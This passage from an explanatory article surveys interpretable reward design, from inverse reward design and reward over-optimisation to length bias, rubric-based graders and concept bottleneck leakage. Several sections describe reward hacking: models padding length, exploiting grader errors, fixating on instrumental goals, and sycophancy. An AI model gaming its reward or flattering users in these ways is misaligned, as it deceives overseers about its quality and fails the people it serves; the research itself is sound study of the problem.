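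The researchers treat the designer's reward as evidence of what she wants. They assume that she is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour on the training map:

P(chosen weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true weights · φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the list of expected feature totals when the robot follows the chosen weights on the training map, and β reflects how good the designer is at choosing weights. No route on that map crosses lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, and the true weight on lava has no effect on the result. The robot therefore learns a lot about dirt and grass but nothing about lava. In the simplest version of the experiment, the robot had a lava feature, and the designer's reward gave it a weight. That weight was readable but arbitrary, because any value would have led to the same behaviour in training.

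The robot then samples many sets of weights that fit the evidence and plans for the worst of them. Some of these sets penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it. The worst case has to be measured against a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature changes which set of weights looks worst. In tests, the best reference point was the average feature totals from the training map.

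In another version, two sensors agreed on every type of terrain in training, but lava registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. A literal robot could head for the lava if its reward relied on the second sensor. The cautious robot could not tell which sensor the designer had meant it to use, so it went to the target on which both agreed.

The hardest versions had no lava feature. For each cell, the robot received 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the designer fitted a linear reward directly to these numbers, using examples of dirt, grass and target, the cautious robot still avoided lava. All the methods did worse when she first trained a classifier to label each cell as one of the three known terrains. The classifier had no label for lava and was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. Its output looked easier to interpret than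 50 unnamed numbers, but it did not show that the terrain was new.

A robot that plans for the worst case would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it ask the designer when it is unsure. The method also requires that some linear combination of the features come close to the true reward. There might be no such combination if the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, also assumes a linear reward over features specified in advance.

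### When a reward omits something people value

The harm in Lavaland came from something new, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that an incomplete reward can also cause harm in a familiar world if an agent optimises it for long enough. Its example is a recommendation system whose designers value the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They include only the first two in the reward because those are easier to measure. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to no more than 100.

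Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and then shifts attention evenly towards the two quantities in its reward:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

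At first the reward and the true value rise together. After the true value peaks, it falls while the reward keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. The last step raises the reward by only 0.14 and lowers the true value by 1.86. Someone who checked the system early on would have found the incomplete reward working well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this result. An agent optimises a fixed reward that rises with some of the attributes people value but ignores at least one. They show that the true value eventually falls below any level one cares to name, under these assumptions:

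- People always prefer more of each attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so the agent cannot increase them all indefinitely.
- Changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.
- The agent keeps optimising until the reward is as high as it can get.

The third assumption typically holds when each attribute has diminishing returns or rising costs. It fails if people would always trade one unit of diversity for one unit of revenue, for example, no matter how little diversity was left. The fourth assumption explains why the loss in the table is modest, since diversity and well-being stop at zero there. The reward can be any increasing function of its attributes, including a linear one with positive weights, so adjusting those weights does not help as long as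 they stay positive and the attribute is still missing.

Real developers rarely meet the last assumption, because they stop training and replace rewards that go wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in their model, the true value keeps rising if people regularly update the reward to include whatever they currently care about most, provided that the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Another solution is to stop the agent from affecting any attribute outside its reward. Both solutions are difficult in practice, since people may not know what they have left out.

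Even a reward with a full list of features can fail if one weight is slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a reward that gives a little credit to an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real goal. In its main example, reaching the real goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. Staying at the instrumental goal earns on average only a twentieth of the large reward, but does so continuously, so the agent never moves on. A person reading the weights could easily dismiss such a small one as harmless.

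*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the same premise. It models a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation of them.

### Response length in language models

Reward models for language models usually learn their own features, but a simple hand-coded feature can explain much of what they reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied one such feature, the number of tokens in a response. Earlier researchers had noticed that reinforcement learning makes responses longer, but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm.

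Singhal and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences. They grouped responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin, where any gain must come from something other than length.

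| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. When the researchers penalised the model more strongly for departing from its original behaviour, the share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. Stack may have a higher share partly because its responses were already close to the maximum length.

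The researchers also tried to remove the length bias from the reward models. On WebGPT, balancing the training pairs so that longer responses were preferred no more often than shorter ones changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13. But accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests the reward model had learned little from this dataset apart from length. Data augmentation worked better, with a correlation of 0.35 and an accuracy of 62.5%.

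These figures describe small models from 2023, so they don't show how much length matters to current reward models, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still listed length bias in 2026.

The last row of the table comes from replacing the learned reward with a formula that has a single hand-coded feature:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

This reward is fully interpretable, but it omits almost everything people want from an answer, including whether it is true. Models trained on it still beat the original models about as often as models trained on the learned reward did. The judges were language models and may have favoured longer responses, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while responses from the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won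 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for departing from the original model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. If so, the penalty made up for some of what the reward left out, and a developer who looked only at the win rates would not have known that anything was missing.

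## Can a language model score the features and leave the weighing to a linear head?

A programmer can write code that counts an answer's words, but not code that reliably checks whether the answer is true or whether a refusal is judgmental. A language model can at least attempt both. Several research groups have therefore replaced the code with a language model, the grader, which scores each response against written criteria, often called rubric items. The design usually has four steps:

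1. People write the criteria, or have a language model write them.
2. The grader reads a prompt and a response and returns a number for each criterion.
3. Developers set the weights by hand or fit them to comparisons between responses.
4. They train a model towards responses with a high weighted sum.

The formula is the same as before, except that φⱼ(x) is now the grader's score on criterion j. Each feature is defined in plain English and can concern almost anything a person can describe. The drawback is that a large neural network computes its score.

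### Early designs

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, had a language model score responses on 13 criteria, such as factuality, readability and "enough detail", and added the response's length as a fourteenth feature. They tried both GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) as graders. After standardising the scores, they subtracted one response's scores from the other's in each pair and fitted a regularised logistic regression to the differences, which gave a reward with 14 weights.

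For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on the same data by attaching a linear head to Flan-T5-XL. They then had a smaller model write 16 responses to each prompt and selected the one each reward scored highest. Another language model, Claude 2, compared the selected response with a random one from the same 16. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the selected response.

| Reward | Conversations with an assistant | Questions posted online |
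|---|---|---|
| Criteria scored by GPT-3.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Criteria scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74% | 58% |
| Standard reward model on Flan-T5-XL | 59% | 56% |

The fairest comparison is between the two rewards built on Flan-T5-XL. The criteria helped considerably on conversations, but on online questions the difference was smaller than the standard errors.

The linear reward was also more stable. Go and colleagues fitted each kind of reward twice, on separate halves of the data, and checked whether the two fits gave similar scores to the responses that one of them had picked. The linear rewards agreed closely once they had about 500 comparisons, while the standard reward models diverged. Such agreement is expected with only 14 weights, and it doesn't show that the scores are right, because both fits relied on the same grader.

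The weights need careful interpretation. With GPT-3.5 as the grader, the largest were helpfulness (0.246), enough detail (0.235) and factuality (0.187). The labels in this dataset record which response people found more helpful, so a high weight on "helpfulness" mostly shows that GPT-3.5's overall verdict matches theirs. With Flan-T5-XL, the largest weight was +0.420 on "fail-to-consider-context". A high score on this criterion probably means that the fault is absent, because in the paper's sample scores, which come from GPT-3.5, full answers score higher on it than one-word answers do. A person who went by the name alone would therefore mistake the positive weight for a reward for the fault.

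People don't have to choose the criteria by hand. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) finds features automatically. It reports about the same performance as Go and colleagues' list when the number of features is equal, and better performance when it uses more features.

Researchers at OpenAI used a similar design to control how a chatbot refuses requests. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), they explain that human labellers tend to fill gaps in their instructions with their own preferences. For example, some favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

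Mu and colleagues broke the desired behaviour into yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". For each statement, the feature is the probability the grader gives to "yes". They also combined these probabilities into broader features, such as the probability that a response is an ideal refusal. They used 20 features for requests that the chatbot should refuse outright, 23 for requests that need a gentler refusal, and 18 for requests that it should answer.

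To fit the weights, they had a language model write responses of known quality. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as moralising, and a response that gives the user the forbidden content. The order follows from the policy, so nobody has to rank them. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's prompts. During reinforcement learning, the reward was:

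total reward = score from a neural reward model + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

When a language model scores the features and a linear head weighs them, only the weighted sum is readable. The neural reward model had learned only from comparisons of helpfulness, and whether a refusal beats a harmful answer depends on both parts. The broad features also repeat information from the narrow ones, so an apology can affect the score through several weights.

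The trained chatbot scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. It was about as safe as the chatbot trained on human labels but refused far fewer harmless requests.

### Turning a constitution into features

Both groups worked with short lists of criteria. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, started from a much broader document, the constitution in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 items. Each item quotes a passage, defines one behaviour and describes what each score means. For example, one item concerns users who argue cleverly for crossing a line the constitution treats as absolute. A response scores 0 if it holds firm, 1 if it hedges or offers to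 make an exception "just this once", and 2 if it crosses the line or comes close.

Gaebler and colleagues set four requirements for the items:

- **Coverage.** The items should together cover the behaviours that matter for the reward. Otherwise, changing one weight could shift behaviour that no item measures.
- **Coherence.** Each item should measure a single behaviour. The researchers split an item on political balance into one for left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments, because a single score could not distinguish a response that develops both sides from one that develops neither.
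- **Monotonicity.** A higher score should always mean more of the behaviour. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so each fault has its own item. On a single scale the best feedback would be in the middle, and a linear head can only reward one end.
- **Judgeability.** The grader must be able to score the item from what it can see. The researchers left out deliberate underperformance because a single response does not show how well the model could have done.

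They then had a language model score the same responses repeatedly and revised the items on which its scores were inconsistent.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was harder to score. The first version of the item looked for signs such as praise, but praise is appropriate when the work is good. In the final version, the grader rewrites the prompt without the user's opinion, gets a new response from the same model and compares it with the original response. Suppose a user says they dislike a solution, and the model rates it 3 out of 5. If the new response rates it 5, the original response had moved towards the user's view. The grader scores the size of the shift from 0 to 4. A shift away from the user's view counts towards a separate item, "performative independence". The researchers used the same method to check whether details about a person's identity change a response.

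This measures sycophancy better than the tone of one response does, because it shows the effect of changing the suspected cause. But two replies can also differ by chance, so any single score is noisy.

### Fitting the weights

Many of the 329 items describe situations that rarely came up in the experiments. Gaebler and colleagues kept the 89 items whose scores varied enough in at least one experiment or whose weights they planned to change. They fitted a separate reward for each of three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

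Each model scored the responses on all 89 items. It also ranked them, with the full constitution in its prompt, by picking the best response, setting it aside, picking the best of the rest, and so on. The researchers fitted the weights with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings. At each step, the probability of picking a response is e to the power of its reward, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the responses that remain. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is:

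e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49

Fitting means finding the 89 weights that make the observed rankings most likely. There were about 800 rankings for each model.

The researchers compared the fitted rewards with five neural reward models. On requests where helpfulness conflicts with safety, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the neural models about as well as the neural models agreed with each other. The reward for GPT-OSS agreed less well, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45, and agreement was also lower in the other experiments. Agreement does not prove that a reward is good, since neural reward models can favour sycophancy.

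### Changing one weight at a time

Gaebler and colleagues then changed some of the weights by hand. For each of about a thousand prompts, they took a fixed set of candidate responses, selected the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. Only the reward changed from one run to the next.

The first test used questions on 25 political topics, such as "What do you think about stricter gun control?" The researchers raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal arguments by the same amount. All three models moved towards conservative positions, including on seven topics left out of training. By varying these weights, the researchers could move the models across about the same political range that a collection of existing models covers. Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that range.

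The second test raised the weights on four items about helpfulness, such as "treating the user as an intelligent adult" and "engagement with the user's final goals". The prompts came from a dataset of harmful requests, and were ones for which people had judged the more helpful response to be less safe. The models became more helpful but also more harmful, although none of the four items mentions harm and the weights on the harm items stayed the same. This happened because the more helpful candidate responses were usually more harmful, which a person who read only the names and weights could easily have missed.

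The two adjustments were largely independent. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weights made some models more liberal, particularly Gemma when it had strongly conservative weights. Scores on general tests of knowledge and instruction following stayed broadly stable, though some fine-tuned models scored below the originals. The researchers trained only once per setting, so the variation between runs is unknown.

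The sycophancy experiment best shows the benefit of a readable reward. The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings had a positive weight on sycophancy, even though Gemma ranked the responses with the constitution, which discourages sycophancy, in its prompt. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could replace it with a penalty, much as the pneumonia researchers could correct the weight on asthma. They tested the models by asking each one to rate the same text for a user who liked it and for a user who disliked it. The penalty greatly reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The gap also shrank for arguments, although the models had trained on poems and mathematical solutions.

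The positive weight may partly reflect a correlated item, but a higher sycophancy score would have raised the reward either way. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted rewards with sign constraints, with similar results.

### Biased labels

Omitting a feature usually makes a reward worse, but it can also keep the reward from learning a prejudice. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to recommend one of two jobs to a person with a male or female name. Women made up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. The researchers then flipped a growing share of the models' preferences between the two recommendations to match gender stereotypes.

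Neural reward models learned the bias, and so did the language models trained on their selections. Those language models also became more likely to recommend films along gender lines, although the biased preferences were only about jobs. Training with the linear reward hardly changed the recommendations. One of its items measures whether a person's identity affects the response, but no item records which gender benefits. The head could therefore learn to reward or penalize unequal treatment, but it could not directly learn, for example, to favor recommending nursing to women. It could still learn a bias through other items that correlate with stereotypical recommendations.

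The comparison is not quite even because the researchers trained the neural reward models on 400 biased pairs, but fitted the linear reward to 200 biased pairs together with the unchanged rankings from the other three experiments. About three quarters of the linear reward's data was free of the added bias, which may explain part of its resistance. The linear reward also cannot learn any preference that the items cannot express, including ones that developers would like it to learn.

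### Learned criteria, with and without weights

Some researchers also learn the criteria from comparisons. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, had a language model look at pairs of responses and propose criteria that tell the better one from the worse one. They kept about a thousand of these criteria in a bank and used up to six for each prompt. The score for a pair is:

F = α₁(x)w₁z₁ + α₂(x)w₂z₂ + … + αₙ(x)wₙzₙ

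Here zᵢ is the grader's comparison of the two responses on criterion i, and wᵢ is a general weight that cannot be negative. The factor αᵢ(x) measures how relevant the criterion is to the prompt, and is zero for most criteria. For instance, a criterion about code should not count in a conversation about grief.

The name refers to maximum-margin classifiers, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Sun and colleagues fit the weights with the same logistic loss as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, but use the idea of a margin to improve the criteria. After each round of fitting, they look for pairs that the score ranks incorrectly, or correctly by only a small margin. They then have a language model write a plausible but slightly worse response for each pair, and derive new criteria from these hard cases.

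They tested the method on 1,147 pairs from RubricBench, a benchmark whose responses are hard to tell apart. The grader was GPT-OSS-120B throughout:

| Criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the grader for each prompt | 59.0% |
| Learned, with equal weights | 64.3% |
| Learned, with learned weights | 82.8% |
| Written by people for each prompt | 83.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the weights, which is a good reason to fit them rather than count every criterion equally. The improvement was much smaller on broader benchmarks, where the method averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same grader without criteria. A neural reward model averaged 90.3%.

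This reward is harder to read than a single list of weights. A small neural network computes αᵢ(x) from the words in the prompt, so a person can see how much a criterion counts for one prompt but can't infer its importance for the next. The contributions are still useful for finding mistakes. When a user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the reward was higher for a list of suggestions than for the finished text. The deciding criteria were about clear bullet points and coherence. The bank had no criterion for whether the response did what the user asked, so developers could add one.

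Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, keep the criteria but drop the numerical weights. In their method, Auto-Rubric, a language model writes criteria that explain why people preferred one response to another, and revises them until a judge model using them picks the preferred response. An algorithm then selects criteria that overlap as little as possible. The list stopped improving after 70 comparisons, when it had about 60 criteria. The researchers arranged these under five headings. The judge model reads this list and picks the better response.

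The criteria raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark from 74.4% to 80.9%. A reward model that other researchers had trained from Qwen3-8B on 26 million comparisons scored 78.2%. Most of the judge's ability came from earlier training, since it already reached 74.4% without the criteria, though Xie and colleagues present the result as a huge reduction in the data needed. A stronger neural reward model averaged 90.9% across four benchmarks, above the best result for their method, 88.9%.

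Without weights, a person can read all the criteria but can't calculate how much each one contributed to a verdict or halve the importance of one. The researchers instead measure a criterion's importance by removing it and recording how much accuracy drops. This can be misleading when criteria overlap. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a rubric dataset in which most examples had at least seven criteria. They randomly deleted a few criteria from the examples and retrained a reward model each time. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.42 percentage points. Each of those criteria might look unimportant by the removal test, even if they matter as a group.

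### How reliable are the scores?

A person can inspect the weights, but each one multiplies a score from a neural network grader, and the accuracy of that score depends heavily on the grader. Mu and colleagues tested four sizes of model on their yes-or-no statements about a set of labelled responses. The smallest answered correctly 44% of the time, the next two 68% and 75%, and the largest 94%. The researchers had used the same responses to tune the grader's prompts, so accuracy on new responses may be lower.

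The way developers ask for a score also affects how useful it is. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 70B, when asked for a score between 0 and 1, nearly always returned 0, 0.5 or 1, which made it hard to tell the rules apart. Using the probability that the model would answer "yes" gave finer scores but worked poorly when a rule was irrelevant to the prompt, such as a rule about animal protection and a prompt about cybercrime. The researchers had to change the question so that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" would both fall in such cases.

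A score can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In an example from Go and colleagues, GPT-3.5 gave a factuality score of 0.278, where 0 is the average for the training data, to the false statement that "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted the Mona Lisa in the late 18th century. The answer "Robots", to a question about what one can create with Java, received −0.569, although people do program robots in Java. In these two cases the score seems to follow length or detail more than truth. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current graders would probably do better on the Mona Lisa, but a reader cannot detect such errors from the weight on factuality.

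Grading errors also distort the weights. In least-squares regression with uncorrelated features, random errors with the same variance as the true scores halve the fitted weight. A low weight may therefore mean that the grader measures the criterion badly rather than that people care little about it. This could be one reason why Go and colleagues' two graders led to different weights. Systematic errors are worse because more data doesn't remove them. If a grader gives confident answers an extra point for honesty, and honesty has a weight of 0.5, confidence adds 0.5 to the reward but is counted as honesty.

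Developers can reduce these errors by asking the grader narrow questions. Mu and colleagues found that language models are more accurate on such questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they have to apply a whole policy at once. *SAVeR²* (2026), which describes a safety training method, reports that explicit scoring guidelines brought a grader's scores closer to those of human annotators. Developers can also replace the grader to check how much the results depend on it. Sun and colleagues kept the criteria and weights they had learned with GPT-OSS-120B and tried four other graders, whose accuracy on RubricBench was between 77.4% and 82.4%. This suggests that the criteria don't depend on one particular grader, although two graders can reach the same accuracy and still give different individual scores.

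The constitution experiment has a more specific weakness because each model scored the items, ranked the responses and then trained on the result. If Gemma mistakes confidence for honesty, the error can appear in both its scores and its rankings. The fitted reward would then predict the rankings well, and nothing in the weights would look wrong. The final tests were more independent. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged political lean, helpfulness and harm, and the tests of sycophancy and gender bias used the models' ratings and choices directly.

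### Training against the grader

Scoring errors become more harmful when a model trains to get high scores, because training favours any response that the grader overrates. Gaebler and colleagues report this effect on a small scale. Some sycophancy remained even under the strongest penalty, partly because a more sycophantic response sometimes received a lower sycophancy score than a less sycophantic one. A larger penalty cannot fix that, because it makes the selection depend more on the faulty score. Averaging several scores would reduce random errors, but not systematic ones.

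Gaebler and colleagues' training did little to test whether a model could exploit the grader. The reward was used only to choose among two to nine prepared responses per prompt, so the model could not find new kinds of response that the grader overrates. In reinforcement learning it could, because the model writes new responses throughout training. Gaebler and colleagues note that earlier researchers have found rewards based on graded items to be exploitable, and they leave open how exploitable their own reward would be.

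There is some evidence that graded criteria resist exploitation better than standard reward models. Go and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the truth, trained new rewards on its preferences, and used each new reward to pick the best of up to 256 responses. As the number of responses grew, all the new rewards came to overestimate the quality of their picks (over-optimisation), but the linear rewards did so less. Xie and colleagues had their judge label pairs of responses and trained a model on its choices. That model won 54.2% of comparisons on one benchmark, and 57.0% after a correction for length and style. The same correction lowered the win rate of a model trained with a neural reward model from 55.1% to 50.3%, which suggests that this model had gained more from style. Neither experiment used reinforcement learning against the criteria. Mu and colleagues did, with good results,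 but their reward also included a neural reward model.

Reinforcement learning may also limit how far developers can change the weights. *SAVeR²* combines scores for qualities such as harmlessness, consistency and usefulness, and giving one of them four times the weight of the others made training unstable and worsened the final results. Gaebler and colleagues could weight one behaviour much more heavily, in some runs giving it absolute priority, but they were only choosing among fixed responses.

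If a model starts to exploit the grader, a linear head at least helps developers find out where. Suppose the average reward rises by 2 points during training, and 1.8 of them come from the item on expressing uncertainty. Developers then know which responses to read first. They still have to read them, because the item's contribution would rise whether the model had become more honest about its uncertainty or had learned to add "I may be wrong" to every answer.

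## Does a named feature keep its meaning when a network is trained to produce it?

A prompted grader receives the definition of a criterion each time it scores a response. Developers can instead train a network on labelled examples to compute the named features directly. The network then learns each feature from labels rather than from its definition, and in some designs it also learns from the final task. Its outputs can therefore carry information that their names don't cover, even though the head still has one weight per name and the model looks just as readable.

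### The concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps. A network g turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into scores ĉ for a short list of concepts, such as "bone spurs" and "narrow joint space". A second model f sees only those scores and predicts the label:

x → g → ĉ → f → predicted label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this design, which researchers had used for recognising faces and animals before ordinary neural networks overtook it in accuracy. They resize one layer of a network so that it holds one number per concept, and penalise each number for differing from the concept's label. They compared three ways of training:

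- **Independent.** g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The two are only connected after training.
- **Sequential.** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint.** Both learn together by minimising the error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts. A small λ lets training change the concept scores in whatever way helps to predict the label.

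One test used 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts from radiology and an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. The other used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. f was a small neural network for the X-rays and a linear head for the birds.

| Training | Typical error in the X-ray grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
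| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to decide the grade. It reduced accuracy on birds, although the models got only about 3% of the concepts wrong. Linear probes for the same concepts, trained on the ordinary network's activations, got 9% wrong.

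A bottleneck can also reduce a model's reliance on spurious correlations, which hold in the training data but not in the task. Koh and colleagues pasted birds of each species onto one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, and the joint model misclassified 48%. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so in training the concept appeared against many backgrounds and was less correlated with any one of them.

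### Correcting the concepts by hand

A radiologist who notices that a "bone spur" is only a flaw in the image can change that score, and f will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset. Correcting just two concepts reduced the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird classification also improved, but a large gain required correcting several groups of concepts. No radiologists took part, and the bird results assume an expert who never misjudges a concept.

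When all ten X-ray concepts were corrected, the independently trained model did best, because its f had learned from true concepts. A jointly trained model with a λ of 0.01 got slightly worse when given the true values. Its concept scores no longer matched their names, and f had apparently come to depend on the mismatch. Corrections also helped less when f was linear, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a linear head for its readability. Koh and colleagues could not explain why linearity reduced the benefit.

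### How a score can carry more than its name

Suppose that all the patients in a group have bone spurs, and that half have severe arthritis and half have mild arthritis. The network gives "bone spurs" a score of 0.7 for the severe cases and 0.6 for the mild ones. If we round the scores to yes or no, every patient gets a yes, so the rounded scores can't separate the two groups. But a linear head with a weight of 100 and a constant of −65 gives the severe cases +5 and the mild ones −5, which separates them perfectly. Its largest contribution is labeled "bone spurs", even though all of these patients have them.

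This is called leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that the soft scores ĉ give about the label y when the hard, yes-or-no concepts c are already known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the example, a patient known to have bone spurs has an even chance of severe arthritis, which is one bit of uncertainty. The score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

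A concept's score can also leak information about other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) treats this as a separate and usually less serious problem, and notes that it may help a model correct its errors. But a person reading the contributions would still credit the wrong concept.

### Experiments on leakage

A model that uses only one concept should not predict the label better than the concept's true value does. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, checked this by training X-ray models with a single concept each. The joint models beat the true value for all ten concepts. In the most extreme case, the joint model had an error of 0.44, compared with 0.80 for a model given the true concept. Using all ten concepts only lowered the joint model's error to 0.42, so the bottleneck hardly restricted it.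 The independent models had errors close to those of models given the true concepts.

Joint training encourages leakage, but leakage also occurs without it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the concepts "is a four" and "is a five", using images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The true concepts were the same for every image, so they could not support better than 50% accuracy, yet the second network reached 69%. A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, and that distance varies with the shape of the digit.

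Concepts can predict the label even when they have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues also split the images with random planes through the space of pixel values, and used the side each image fell on as a concept. Soft scores for 100 such concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92% accuracy, compared with 99% for a network that saw the pixels. Accurate predictions from named concepts are therefore weak evidence that those concepts determine the label.

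Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the label depended on three concepts, but the model had only two of them. Predicting the label from the true values of those two gave an AUC of 0.875, while the joint model reached 0.999. Each of the joint model's two scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The features themselves, not just their weights, had absorbed the missing concept, so inspecting the weights more carefully would not have helped.

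Researchers have used saliency maps, which mark the most influential pixels in an image, to check what a concept score depends on. In Margeloiu and colleagues' maps, "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and "leg colour" did not depend on the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that bird models can predict a concept for a body part that is not visible in the image. The labels probably explain some of this. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a network could recognise a crow and infer black wings. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) cautions against concluding that the models cannot do better before testing them on datasets that label each image separately. Margeloiu and colleagues also concede that saliency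 maps may be a poor way to find what a concept score depends on.

### Cures and what they cost

The simplest way to prevent this leakage is to give the head only yes-or-no values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts were useless for predicting the label. Accuracy was high with soft scores and fell to about 50% with yes-or-no values, as it should. The drawback is that a borderline bone spur then counts as much as an obvious one. The paper therefore estimates uncertainty by running the concept network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Averaging the yes-or-no values from these runs did not bring the leakage back, but averaging the soft scores did.

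*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* defines leakage so that hard (yes-or-no) concepts cannot leak. Mahinpei and colleagues disagree, because 100 random yes-or-no concepts still predicted whether a number was odd or even with 78% accuracy. The disagreement is partly about what "leakage" means. If it means information beyond the yes-or-no values, a head that sees only those values can't use any. But a network that answers yes to "black wings" whenever it recognises a crow has a misleading feature, even though its output is only yes or no.

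Two other fixes worked less well. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed score to a model, hoping it would capture a missing concept. It didn't do so reliably, and in some runs it captured information about the named concepts. They also tried concept whitening, which removes the correlations between scores, but they could still predict each concept from the scores meant for others because uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other.

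Independent training prevents the head from learning to use leaked information, because the head receives only true concepts during training. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that this may be the only version that works as intended. On the bird task, its error rate was 4 percentage points higher than that of joint training and 6.5 points higher than that of the ordinary network.

Leakage can at least be a useful warning. If soft scores predict the label much better than the true concepts do, the list of concepts probably needs revising.

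### A reward model with weights that depend on the prompt

ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues present in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), also computes named scores from its activations and then computes the reward from those scores. They froze an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and fitted a linear probe for each of 19 attributes, such as honesty, verbosity and code readability.

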